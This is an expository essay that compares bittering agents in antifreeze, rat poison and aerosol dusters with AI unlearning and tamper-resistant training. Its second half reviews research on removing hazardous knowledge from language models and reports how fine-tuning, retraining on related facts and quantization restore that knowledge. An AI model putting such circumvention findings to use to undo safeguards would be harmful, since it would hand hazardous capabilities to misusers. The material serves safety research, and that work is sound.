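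Jacqueline Elder of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for household products, was more cautious. A 1992 study by her agency had concluded that bittering agents are best suited to products that cause no serious harm in one to three mouthfuls but become dangerous in larger amounts. They are unsuitable for products that can kill in one or two swallows, because a child will probably drink some before noticing the taste. Elder said there was still limited evidence that denatonium reduced the amount people swallowed.

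California officials had also considered replacing ethylene glycol with propylene glycol, which works in car engines too and is so much less toxic that food manufacturers use it as an additive. Staff at the state's waste management board thought this would give the greatest protection. But California used about 20 million gallons of antifreeze a year, equal to about 40 per cent of American propylene glycol production, and recyclers would have had to keep the two liquids apart. The staff instead recommended the bittering agent, which faced no comparable obstacle. Austria and Switzerland, by contrast, already allowed shops to sell only propylene glycol antifreeze.

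Congress did not pass the bittering bill. Seventeen states had bittering laws of their own, according to *Clinical Features of Reported Ethylene Glycol Exposures in the United States* (Jobson, Hogan and colleagues, 2015). In 2012 the manufacturers' trade association agreed with the Humane Society Legislative Fund, an animal welfare group, that the association's members would add denatonium voluntarily.

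### Taste trials

In *Research on the Effectiveness of Denatonium Benzoate as a Deterrent*, Berning, Griffith and Wild (1982) offered 108 children aged 18 to 47 months a weak, soapy-tasting drink with or without denatonium. Those who got the bitter version drank significantly less, were less likely to accept a second taste, and were more likely to react with immediate and intense dislike. The researchers expected the additive to make a child less likely to take several swallows of detergent, but not to eliminate the risk.

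In *Bittering agents in the prevention of accidental poisoning*, Sibert and Frude (1991) added 10 parts per million of denatonium to orange juice, which children normally like, and offered it to 33 children aged 17 to 36 months. Thirty took some, but only seven would take more than 10 grams, or roughly two mouthfuls. Sibert and Frude thought denatonium could well prevent accidental poisoning by household products of mild to moderate toxicity, a range close to the one the safety commission later recommended.

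The trials leave little doubt that most young children find denatonium disgusting, but seven of the 30 who tried the juice, nearly a quarter, kept drinking it. Antifreeze laws require at least three times the concentration used in the juice, which might have deterred more of them.

Trials of bittering agents in children cannot reproduce an accident, because researchers can only use harmless drinks, and an adult offers them and watches. The number of mouthfuls a child takes is also only a proxy for how many children are poisoned, just as an AI model's score on a standard test is only a proxy for how well it resists tampering.

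### Poison-centre records

American poison centres give advice by telephone and record each case. After Oregon and California required bittering agents in antifreeze, researchers could compare cases in those states with earlier ones and with cases in other states.

The main study of antifreeze ingestion by children under five compared 232 cases from places where a bittering law was in force with 6,218 cases from other states or from before the laws took effect. Ingestions were as frequent after the laws as before. The median amount swallowed was the same in both groups, and similar proportions of children needed hospital admission, critical care or dialysis. No child in either group died.

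The study's bittered group had only 232 children, too few to show much about severe poisoning. In the national records that Jobson and colleagues analysed, about one in 270 unintentional exposures to ethylene glycol led to death or a major effect such as seizures. At that rate, 232 ingestions without a bittering agent would produce about one such case, and quite often none, so the study could have missed the benefit of even an additive that prevented every severe poisoning.

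The finding about amounts is harder for supporters to dismiss, because it uses every recorded amount. But a median describes the typical child, who probably takes a sip whether or not the product is bitter. A bittering agent matters most for the rare child who would otherwise drink half a cup, and stopping that child would hardly change the median. The amounts are also often guesses by a parent who arrived afterwards.

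Researchers also could not be sure whether the antifreeze a child had swallowed was bittered. A bottle can sit in a garage for years after a law changes, and a car from Nevada can leak unbittered coolant onto a Californian driveway. Sara Amundson of the Doris Day Animal League, which campaigned for the laws, told the Senate hearing that such movement between states made it impossible to judge whether the laws worked. Putting cases in the wrong group does make a real benefit harder to see, because the two groups then look more alike than they are.

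In *The Impact of Bittering Agents on Suicidal Ingestions of Antifreeze*, White and Litovitz made the same comparison for people who had tried to end their lives, with 130 cases under bittering laws and 3,493 others. The frequency of these ingestions did not change, and they found no significant difference in the amount involved, the treatment people needed or the outcome. The bittered group was even smaller than in the study of children, but severe outcomes are much more common after deliberate ingestion. In Jobson and colleagues' records, 24 per cent of intentional exposures led to death or a major effect. At that rate one would expect about 31 severe outcomes among 130 people, so the study would probably have detected a reduction of half but could easily have missed a reduction of a tenth.

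Mullins and Horowitz asked whether Oregon had a problem for the law to solve. From 1987 to 2003, the state's poison centre recorded 332 exposures to antifreeze and 117 to washer fluid among children under six. The annual number did not change after 1995, and no child died or suffered a major effect before or after. Doctors gave 12 children an antidote as a precaution, but blood tests found no poison in 11 of them and a harmless amount in the other. The researchers also searched coroners' reports from 1994 to 1997 for deaths the poison centre might have missed, and found none.

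The Oregon review concluded that the law had been unnecessary. That seems fair for Oregon's young children, but a state with about 26 recorded exposures a year could go a long time without a death even if the danger were real. Albuquerque's mayor told the Senate hearing that antifreeze had killed three children in New Mexico in recent years. Because there were no serious injuries to prevent in Oregon, the review also cannot show that denatonium failed to prevent them.

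Jobson and colleagues analysed a much larger dataset of 45,097 reported exposures to ethylene glycol from 2006 to 2013, including 154 deaths. They compared the 17 states that had bittering laws with the other 33 and the District of Columbia, and found no significant difference in unintentional ingestions, ingestions by young children, major effects or deaths.

Intentional ingestions were more common in the states with laws. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a hundred. This is weak evidence that bittering does harm, because the study included several comparisons, which made it more likely that one would look significant by accident. The study calls the difference an increase, but a comparison between states cannot establish that the number rose after the laws. States also differ in many other ways. For example, sparsely populated states had more exposures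 per person whether or not they had a law.

The 2012 voluntary agreement complicates the comparison further, because antifreeze in the other states should have contained denatonium during the last two of the study's eight years. Jobson and colleagues also found no change from year to year, but plenty of older antifreeze was presumably still in cars and garages. They acknowledge that denatonium might make poisonings less severe by reducing the amount people swallow, and say this needs more research.

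These four studies overlap because they all draw on poison-centre reports and three use national records, so they should not count as four independent negative results. Together they make it unlikely that bittering agents greatly reduce the number of ingestions. They provide much less evidence about whether a bittering agent occasionally saves a child who would have kept drinking.

### Why disgust may not prevent poisoning

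A bitter taste cannot prevent the first mouthful, and most children take only one. Poison centres count a sip as an ingestion, so a bittering agent could work as intended without changing the number of ingestions. Nor can it prevent exposures by other routes, such as a splash on the skin or in the eyes, which made up about a third of the unintentional exposures in Jobson and colleagues' records.

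California's waste board staff wrote that one or two ounces of antifreeze (about 30 to 60 millilitres) can kill a small child. If a toddler's mouthful is about 5 millilitres, that is six to twelve mouthfuls, which is within the range where the safety commission thought bittering could help. But bittering can only help a child who would drink many mouthfuls of sweet, unbittered antifreeze and who stops early because of the bitter taste. Such children must be rare, since most children stop early anyway or an adult interrupts them.

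A bitter taste does not stop every child from drinking antifreeze. The National Capital Poison Center describes a four-year-old girl who drank a potentially lethal amount of antifreeze that contained a high concentration of Bitrex. An hour later she was drowsy and limp. Doctors treated her with fomepizole, and she went home on her fourth day in hospital with no lasting damage. A single case does not show how often this happens.

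Adults who mean to harm themselves have already decided to do something unpleasant, so there is little reason to expect a bad taste to deter them. Of the 154 people who died in Jobson and colleagues' records, 144 had swallowed ethylene glycol intentionally. A bittering agent that prevented every accidental death in the country would have saved ten people in eight years. A supporter could reasonably consider that worth three cents a gallon, but legislators should not have expected the additive to reduce total deaths by much.

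A less toxic substitute for ethylene glycol would avoid both difficulties, because it would protect even people who keep drinking it. Jobson and colleagues recommend considering such a substitute, as the Californian staff did 14 years earlier.

### Pets

Campaigners had a better argument about pets than about children. Washington State University's veterinary school estimated that antifreeze poisoned as many as 10,000 dogs and cats a year, and that most of them died. Thirteen Californian clinics reported 136 cases and 107 deaths in 2001. There is no reliable national figure because vets do not have to report these cases. A telephone survey by an animal charity in 1996 led to an estimate of 118,000 poisoned animals, which the National Animal Poison Control Center considered greatly exaggerated.

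Bittering all of California's antifreeze would cost about $600,000 a year, at three cents a gallon. McCoy told the senators that treating a poisoned pet cost at least $500, so preventing 1,200 treatments would cover the cost. The waste board's staff estimated that over 7,000 animals were poisoned in the state each year, based on a survey in which two out of three vets said they saw at least one case. On those rough numbers, the law would break even if it prevented about one poisoning in six, without putting any value on the animals themselves.

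It may not prevent even that many. Animals can dislike denatonium. Jobson and colleagues write that one of its first commercial uses was on a Danish pig farm, where it stopped pigs from biting one another's tails. But a teaspoon of antifreeze can kill a cat, which may swallow that much by licking its paws after walking through a puddle. By the safety commission's reasoning, a bitter taste is therefore unlikely to protect cats. The lethal amount for a ten-pound dog is about two tablespoons, so it can survive a lick and the taste has more chance to put it off. Jobson and colleagues cite earlier research in Oregon and California that found no fall in poisonings of people or animals, and the National Capital Poison Center knows of no published data showing a benefit for pets.

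Some of these poisonings are deliberate, often by a neighbour annoyed by a barking dog. A bittering agent might work better here than against suicide, because the dog has to be willing to swallow the poison, however determined the neighbour is.

### Bait that rats must want to eat

Rat poison has to taste good to rats. Poison centres recorded more than 18,000 exposures of children under six to rat and mouse poisons in two years. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the makers of seven of these poisons, sold for use on farms and in homes, to add a bittering agent and a dye. In February 2001 the EPA agreed with the manufacturers to drop both requirements, and it explained its reasons in the Federal Register (2001).

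The dye was meant to stain a child's hands or mouth, so parents would know whether the child had touched the bait. Like an odorant, it would reveal the danger without reducing it. But nobody had found a suitable dye. It had to be temporary and easy to tell apart from food stains, and it would inevitably have damaged carpets and furniture.

The objection to adding a bittering agent to rat bait was that rats can taste it too. Members of the EPA's advisory group who worked in city rat control strongly believed that it made bait less effective. The notice gives no test results to support this, but if the members were right, a household using bitter bait would still have rats and the diseases that rats carry. Manufacturers had little to gain from adding it, because federal rules forbid safety claims on pesticide labels. The EPA also noted that bitter bait is just as toxic as ordinary bait, but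 it still supported manufacturers who wanted to add a bittering agent or a dye voluntarily.

Two environmental groups sued, and in August 2005 a federal court upheld the EPA's decision on the dye but sent its decision on bittering back for reconsideration, according to the agency's *Rodenticides Background* (2010). The EPA's *Final Risk Mitigation Decision for Ten Rodenticides* (2008) noted that few exposed children fell ill, but the agency still considered the number of exposures unacceptably high. Children in low-income families were disproportionately affected.

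The EPA now requires manufacturers to sell consumer rat poison with a bait station, a container that holds the poison securely, and no longer permits loose bait. The station's opening lets rats in but keeps children from reaching the poison, whereas a bitter taste can deter both. Removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model has the same drawback as bittering bait, because legitimate users such as vaccine researchers lose that knowledge too.

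### Aerosol dusters

Aerosol dusters are cans of compressed gas for blowing dust out of keyboards and other electronics. Some people inhale the gas to get high, which can stop the heart. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in the Federal Register (2024) that it knew of 1,039 deaths from inhaling the gas from 2012 to 2021. In 2021 a campaign group, Families United Against Inhalant Abuse, asked the Commission to require a stronger warning and 30 to 40 parts per million of a bittering agent other than denatonium.

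The commission decided bittering would not work. About 70 per cent of the dusters sold already contained a bittering agent, which did not appear to have reduced deaths or injuries. Most of the people who died were adults who had bought the can to inhale it, so they were more like people who drink denatured alcohol than children who find detergent.

Sales figures are a rough way to judge this, because people who inhale the gas might choose brands without a bittering agent. If so, a requirement covering every brand could achieve more than the voluntary practice had. Comparing deaths from bittered and unbittered cans would give better evidence. The trend in deaths is also inconclusive. Recorded deaths fell from 130 in 2016 to 83 in 2021, but death certificates can take years to reach the commission, so the later counts may still rise.

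In July 2024 the commission proposed to ban dusters containing more than 18 milligrams of the two usual propellants, an amount far too small to blow any dust. Like the replacement of ethylene glycol, this would remove the dangerous ingredient. It would also cost legitimate users much more than a bittering agent, since the commission expected the price of a can to more than triple. Its staff assumed that a black market would develop and acknowledged that some people might switch to other intoxicants, an effect they could not estimate. They still put the benefits at more than $16 for every dollar of cost. The trade magazine SPRAY Technology & Marketing has since described the rule as one the commission "previously considered", and its article *Addressing the intentional misuse of aerosol products* reported that members of Congress had introduced two bills on the subject.

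### Child-resistant caps and false reassurance

A child-resistant cap can prevent the first mouthful. American regulators test this packaging on panels of young children, and at least 80 per cent of them must fail to open it within ten minutes, even after an adult has shown them how. Older adults must be able to open it. Jobson and colleagues judged bittering ineffective but describe mandatory child-proof caps as effective in deterring children.

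A cap gives no protection once someone leaves it off or the liquid leaks from a car, and dogs have chewed through the necks of antifreeze bottles. A bittering agent stays in the liquid, so it can complement a cap. In its 1992 study, the safety commission treated bittering as a possible addition to child-resistant packaging and safe storage, not a substitute for them.

The National Capital Poison Center warns that people who know a product contains a bittering agent might relax their normal precautions. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but even a small increase in accidents could cancel a small benefit. Suppose bittering reduced the proportion of accidents that end badly by a tenth. If careless storage then made accidents about 11 per cent more common, just as many children would be harmed as before. The EPA's rule against safety claims on pesticide labels reduces this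 risk, because parents who do not know that a rat poison is bitter have no reason to rely on the bitterness. The rule also gives manufacturers less reason to add the bittering agent.

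## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A bittering agent leaves antifreeze as poisonous as before, and refusal training leaves an AI model with all its dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model while keeping its other abilities, and tamper-resistant training is meant to stop anyone from restoring it. Both can work well on a model that nobody has altered since its release. But outside testers have generally been able to restore the knowledge with a modest amount of further training, often because it was still in the weights.

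### Why developers want more than refusal

A user can get around refusal training by fine-tuning the model or by wording a request cleverly (a jailbreak), and the model will then output any information it has. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning makes a model inherently safer because someone who jailbreaks it gets nothing useful.

A developer could also keep the dangerous material out of the training data, but only before pretraining. A developer who discovers the problem in a finished model would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage of development, whereas unlearning takes a comparatively short round of fine-tuning.

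Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy. European law lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, but a model trained on that data may have memorised it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider removing personal data the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer knows exactly which records to remove. Nobody can list what to remove for weapons in the same way, because a model's ability to help with a weapon may depend on thousands of ordinary facts about biology or chemistry.

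Li and colleagues mainly considered models that companies run on their own servers. If a customer fine-tunes such a model through the company's service, the company can apply unlearning again before it runs the customised version. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune and run their own copies.

### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge to find out whether unlearning has worked, but a public test of how to make weapons would be dangerous. Li and colleagues therefore created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge closely related to the dangerous material. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. One version has 4,157 questions, and later researchers have used a version with 3,668. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000,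 and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

The WMDP benchmark is based on a division of knowledge into three levels. The first is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The second is more specialized knowledge, such as expert virology, and the third is instructions for weapons. WMDP covers the second level and excludes the third. Its questions test knowledge that someone would need before making a weapon, that is closely related to a weapon, or that forms one component of it. A model that loses this knowledge should also be worse at the dangerous tasks that depend on it.

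Li and colleagues checked this assumption with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on the unpublished questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public biology questions are a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive ones. But the same team wrote both sets in the same format, and it did not report a similar check for cybersecurity or chemistry.

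Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25 per cent. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help a misuser, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP doesn't test that ability. It also can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that has it but doesn't show it, which has turned out to be the more serious limitation.

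WMDP remains a standard test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to compare a new method with RMU, an unlearning method from 2024. The models tested, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from models with fewer than ten billion weights.

### How RMU works

Later researchers credit representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to Li and colleagues, although one version of their paper describes a closely related method called CUT. Both methods disrupt the model's internal representations when it processes hazardous text.

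A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations represent information extracted from the text so far. RMU changes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations at one chosen layer, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before.

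The developer keeps an unaltered copy of the model for comparison and chooses a random direction, which stays fixed throughout. The developer then trains the model on two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary. In the CUT experiments, the hazardous collection contained biology papers and computer code related to the WMDP questions, but not the questions themselves. The ordinary collection came from Wikipedia.

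The training procedure tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give RMU's formula for hazardous text, and the formula for ordinary text follows the one in the CUT paper:

Forget loss = the average, over hazardous texts, of the sum over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Retain loss = the average, over ordinary texts, of the sum over tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

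Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | One token of the text |
| h(t) | The activations for that token in the model that the developer is changing |
| h₀(t) | The activations for the same token in the unaltered copy |
| u | The fixed random direction |
| c | A number that sets how far along that direction the target lies |
| ‖ ‖² | The squared distance between two lists of numbers |
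| α | The importance of preserving ordinary ability |

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers for each token, instead of the thousands a real one produces. A hazardous word has activations of (3, 1), and the random target is (3.6, 4.8). The squared distance between them is 0.6² + 3.8², or 14.8, which training reduces by changing the weights. If a change in weights also moved an ordinary word from (2, 5) to (2.5, 5), it would add 0.25 to the retain loss. With α set to 100, that would add 25 to the total loss, while the hazardous word's loss could fall by at most 14.8, so training would change the weights in a different way.

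After many such adjustments, the later layers receive activations for hazardous text that they can't use, and the model guesses or produces gibberish. CUT differs mainly in replacing the random direction with the difference between the model's activations when a prompt describes it as a novice in the subject and when a prompt describes it as an expert.

In tests on Zephyr-7B, CUT reduced the WMDP biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent, both close to what guessing would produce. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. The larger Yi-34B's MMLU score fell more, from 72.9 to 69.0 per cent.

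Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. This test used only one biology and one cybersecurity question. The team also trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the model's activations, and it did little better than chance. None of these tests changed the model's weights, which is what someone with an open-weight model would do.

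### Side effects on legitimate knowledge

Zephyr's average MMLU score fell only slightly, but its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, while those on college biology and computer science stayed about the same. The MMLU questions on virology and computer security are introductory, so the method had removed knowledge that a nursing student or an office network manager might need. Li and colleagues acknowledged that it unlearned too much.

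The obvious remedy, including harmless virology in the ordinary text so that training preserves it, can weaken the unlearning. Li and colleagues had put together such collections for biology and cybersecurity, but found that unlearning worked better with unrelated text from Wikipedia, because similar material could teach the model the hazardous knowledge again. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

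Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Like the permits for milder denatured alcohol, this works only while the seller controls who gets which version.

### Training against simulated tampering

RMU's loss depends only on how the model behaves at release. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed TAR, a method that also accounts for how the model would behave after tampering. They assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but won't use a large fraction of the computing power that the original training took, since anyone with that much could train a new model without safeguards.

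TAR starts with a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning. In an inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps to recover the hazardous knowledge. In an outer loop, the training procedure measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack will work less well next time. It also checks that the untampered model can still handle ordinary text. In the main experiments, the outer loop ran 750 times. The objective is to find the weights θ that minimise:

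a × average of R(attack(θ)) + b × K(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers different kinds of attack. R is small when the tampered model still fails at the hazardous subject. K is small when the untampered model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to their starting values. The numbers a and b control the importance of each goal. Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 3 or 4 and b to 1.

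Calculating exactly how a small change in the original weights affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation, so TAR uses an approximation. It calculates which adjustment would make the tampered weights worse at the hazardous subject, and applies that adjustment to the original weights.

The choice of R also mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model made enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the tampered model spread its predictions widely over the possible next words. With this goal, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

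The researchers then tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent for Llama-3-8B. The scores after tampering are averages over all the attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU at release | RMU after tampering | TAR at release | TAR after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
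| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU and TAR look almost the same at release, but on average, tampering restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed and little of what TAR had suppressed. These averages are less reassuring than they look because TAR's resistance varied against certain kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those simulated in training, and a determined misuser needs only one attack that works.

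TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The model's score on a test of conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The safeguard against hazardous knowledge also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and by 12.6 points in the biology version. Many users would notice a loss of that size, and they could switch to a rival model without the safeguard.

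The amount of computing required is harder to estimate. If each of the 750 outer steps included one full attack of 64 steps, the developer would run 48,000 steps of simulated tampering, about 96 times as many as in a typical test attack. Tamirisa and colleagues use a shortcut for sampling attacks, so the real ratio may be lower. A large company could easily afford this for a small model, but the expense would grow with the size of the model.

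### What outside testers found

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published attempts to undo such safeguards. It found that dozens of fine-tuning steps had consistently been enough to undo leading refusal-training and unlearning methods. The best tamper-resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps in tests by people other than their developers. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples.

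The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because each step usually processes a batch of examples. With batches of 16, an attack of 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, which is within the range that developers report. Casper and colleagues' larger point doesn't depend on whether attacks are measured in steps or examples, because testers eventually undid even methods designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues cite tests only up to 2025, so their evidence doesn't cover the newest methods.

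Developers tend to overestimate their own defences because they train a model against the attacks they have thought of and then test it against similar ones. Tamirisa and colleagues did more than most, adding attacks to their tests after finding some that broke earlier versions of TAR. But Casper and colleagues note that each team has trained against only a narrow class of tampering, and that a safeguard can withstand one kind and fail against another. The US Treasury had a similar experience with antifreeze in 1926, when bootleggers started to purify alcohol that officials had thought nobody could purify.

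The methods that did withstand repeated fine-tuning tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that replacing a model's weights with random numbers would make it perfectly tamper-resistant but useless. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little without a measure of what the model can still do.

### Suppression and removal

If an unlearned model can answer hazardous questions again after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have stayed in the weights, or the attacker may have taught it to the model afresh. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a way to tell these apart. The researcher divides the hazardous facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one helps as little as possible in guessing the other, and unlearns both. The attacker then retrains the model on the first group, and the researcher tests it on the second. If the model can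 answer questions about the second group too, that knowledge had stayed in the weights.

Xiao and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger's finding that, after leading unlearning methods had been applied, retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts recovered more than 88 per cent of its knowledge of the others. Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B. The unlearning method RMU reduced the model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent. After retraining on 80 per cent of the facts, the model scored 54.6 per cent on the rest, which shows that RMU had suppressed nearly all of this knowledge without removing it.

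*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why unlearning can be reversed. Unlearning should weaken the weights that make a dangerous answer more likely. But it is often easier to reduce the training loss by leaving those weights alone and turning previously inactive ones into suppressors. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can then disturb the suppressors, so that the model gives the dangerous answer again.

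The unlearning method FDCU estimates whether each weight currently promotes the dangerous answer. It strongly limits changes to weights that don't, so that training has to weaken the ones that do. It also limits changes to weights that matter for ordinary text. After FDCU, Llama-3-8B scored 31.9 per cent on biology, and retraining raised this only to 32.5 per cent. After a basic unlearning method, retraining raised the score from 37.6 to 52.4 per cent.

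This is a promising result, but an earlier method called CIR did nearly as well, with a rise from 32.4 to 33.4 per cent. The attack was also mild, using a fifth of the unlearned material and a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts relatively few of the model's weights. The main experiments did not include compression of the model or heavier retraining.

Xiao and colleagues explain the problem in terms of activations. When a model reads many hazardous texts, its activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Unlearning mostly changes the activations in the few dominant directions. Those are also the ones that retraining restores fastest, according to their approximate formula:

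Share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−k × v × n)

Here v is how much the activations vary in a given direction, n is the number of retraining steps, and k is a constant. Suppose an attacker has recovered 90 per cent of the change in a dominant direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same number of steps would recover only about 2 per cent. By this formula, recovering 90 per cent in that direction would take a hundred times as many steps, but Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice these minor directions may never return reliably.

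Their method, MCU, leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss, which forces the changes into the minor ones. Adding it to RMU reduced the cybersecurity score after retraining only slightly, from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent. It worked much better when added to a combination of CIR and another unlearning method, where it reduced the score after retraining from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent and left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether jailbreaks or compression would bring the unlearned knowledge back.

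Some researchers have proposed teaching models false information about hazardous procedures instead of trying to make them ignorant. Like poisoned alcohol, this could harm people who don't know about the alteration. Casper and colleagues also report that the false beliefs often fail to carry over to differently worded questions, and that changing one belief can disturb others.

### Compression can bring knowledge back

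People who run open-weight models on their own computers often compress them first to save memory. A common method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, only 16 in a four-bit format. This rounding can unintentionally reverse unlearning, much as a new steel pipe can remove the smell from gas.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this happens because unlearning spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. It estimates that a method that alters all eight billion weights of a Llama model can change each one by only about 0.000002 without harming ordinary abilities. The rounded values are at least about 0.0008 apart, so rounding should erase most of the changes.

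Their results suggest this is only part of the explanation. The original Llama model scored 76.3 per cent on WMDP biology. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 26.0 per cent, and compression raised it to 31.0 per cent. If rounding had cancelled every change, the score should have returned to 76.3. The largest rebound in their main results was on cybersecurity, where one method's score on a Qwen model rose from 27.0 to 40.3 per cent. Several other methods showed no rebound, but some of these had badly damaged the model's general knowledge.

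Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, finds the layers most responsible for the hazardous answers and changes only about 3 per cent of the model's weights. It then enlarges any change that is too small to survive rounding. With this method, compression lowered the Llama model's score on the biology questions from 43.0 to 39.0 per cent, and its general knowledge score fell by only three points.

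Still, 39 per cent is well above guessing, and the Qwen model scored 58.1 per cent on biology after unlearning and compression. MANSU's changes survive compression, but they leave much of the knowledge in place. The main experiments also did not test the effect of retraining the model.

### Preventing a model from learning later

Even perfect removal wouldn't stop an attacker from teaching the model the subject from scratch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make this harder in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's errors. Some units inside a model behave like gates. When a gate's input is strongly negative, small changes to that input have almost no effect on the output, so fine-tuning gets little information about how to adjust the weights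 that feed into the gate.

GSU trains a copy of the model on forbidden material to find which gates become more active. It then discards the copy and trains the original model to keep those gates in the unresponsive range, suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ones.

The researchers tested GSU on Zephyr-7B, which already had the hazardous knowledge. After 125 steps of retraining, the model scored 34.1 per cent on WMDP biology with GSU, 34.8 per cent with plain RMU and 65.4 per cent with no defence. GSU's advantage over RMU was therefore less than one point.

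RMU had done far worse in other studies. After tampering, it scored 64.9 per cent on biology in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests and 49.8 per cent in Xiao and colleagues'. The models, questions and retraining material differed, so these scores are not directly comparable. Still, the most likely reason for RMU's good result here is that the attack was weaker. If so, GSU's result may also look better than it should. Researchers need common tests to settle such questions, and shared test suites such as TamperBench are meant to provide them.

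GSU had mixed results on models that had never learned the forbidden material, in this case facts about invented authors. The researchers measured how much of this material each model could reproduce while remaining useful for other tasks. For a Llama model with one billion weights, GSU reduced the highest score during the attack from 50.1 to 27.9 per cent. For a Qwen model with nine billion, the score was 98.4 per cent with GSU and 98.5 per cent without it, so a long enough attack overcame the defence.

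Tampering also reopened some of the gates. In a two-billion-weight Qwen model, it reversed about 70 per cent of the reduction in the gates' responsiveness. Legitimate users seem to lose little, since three protected models learned economics from further training almost as well as unprotected ones. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test unrestricted retraining with unlimited computing power, and they note that the method may fail if the attacker's material differs too much from the developer's.

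### Can anyone separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge?

Many of these technical problems might be solvable, but Barez and colleagues object that even perfect unlearning would take dual-use knowledge away from defenders as well as attackers. A security engineer, for example, has to understand how an attack works to stop it.

They also argue that a model may be able to reconstruct removed knowledge. If a developer removes a particular method of making a dangerous chemical, the model might work it out again from ordinary chemistry or suggest a different route with other materials. More capable models would presumably be better at this. The developer could remove more of the surrounding subject, but then legitimate users lose more too, as the damage to Zephyr's knowledge of virology shows.

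Unlearning does little harm to other users if a misuser mainly lacks a few obscure facts, which a developer can remove. If the misuser mainly lacks general scientific skill, the developer would have to remove the skill that makes the model valuable. The first case seems more plausible for some parts of virology than for cybersecurity, where finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit it.

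Defenders of these methods can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being permanent or precise. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful tampering sufficiently difficult. Tamper-resistant training would then work roughly like a denaturant that is hard to distil out of alcohol.

The need for computing power alone is unlikely to make tampering difficult. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the need for suitable training data would be a more serious obstacle.

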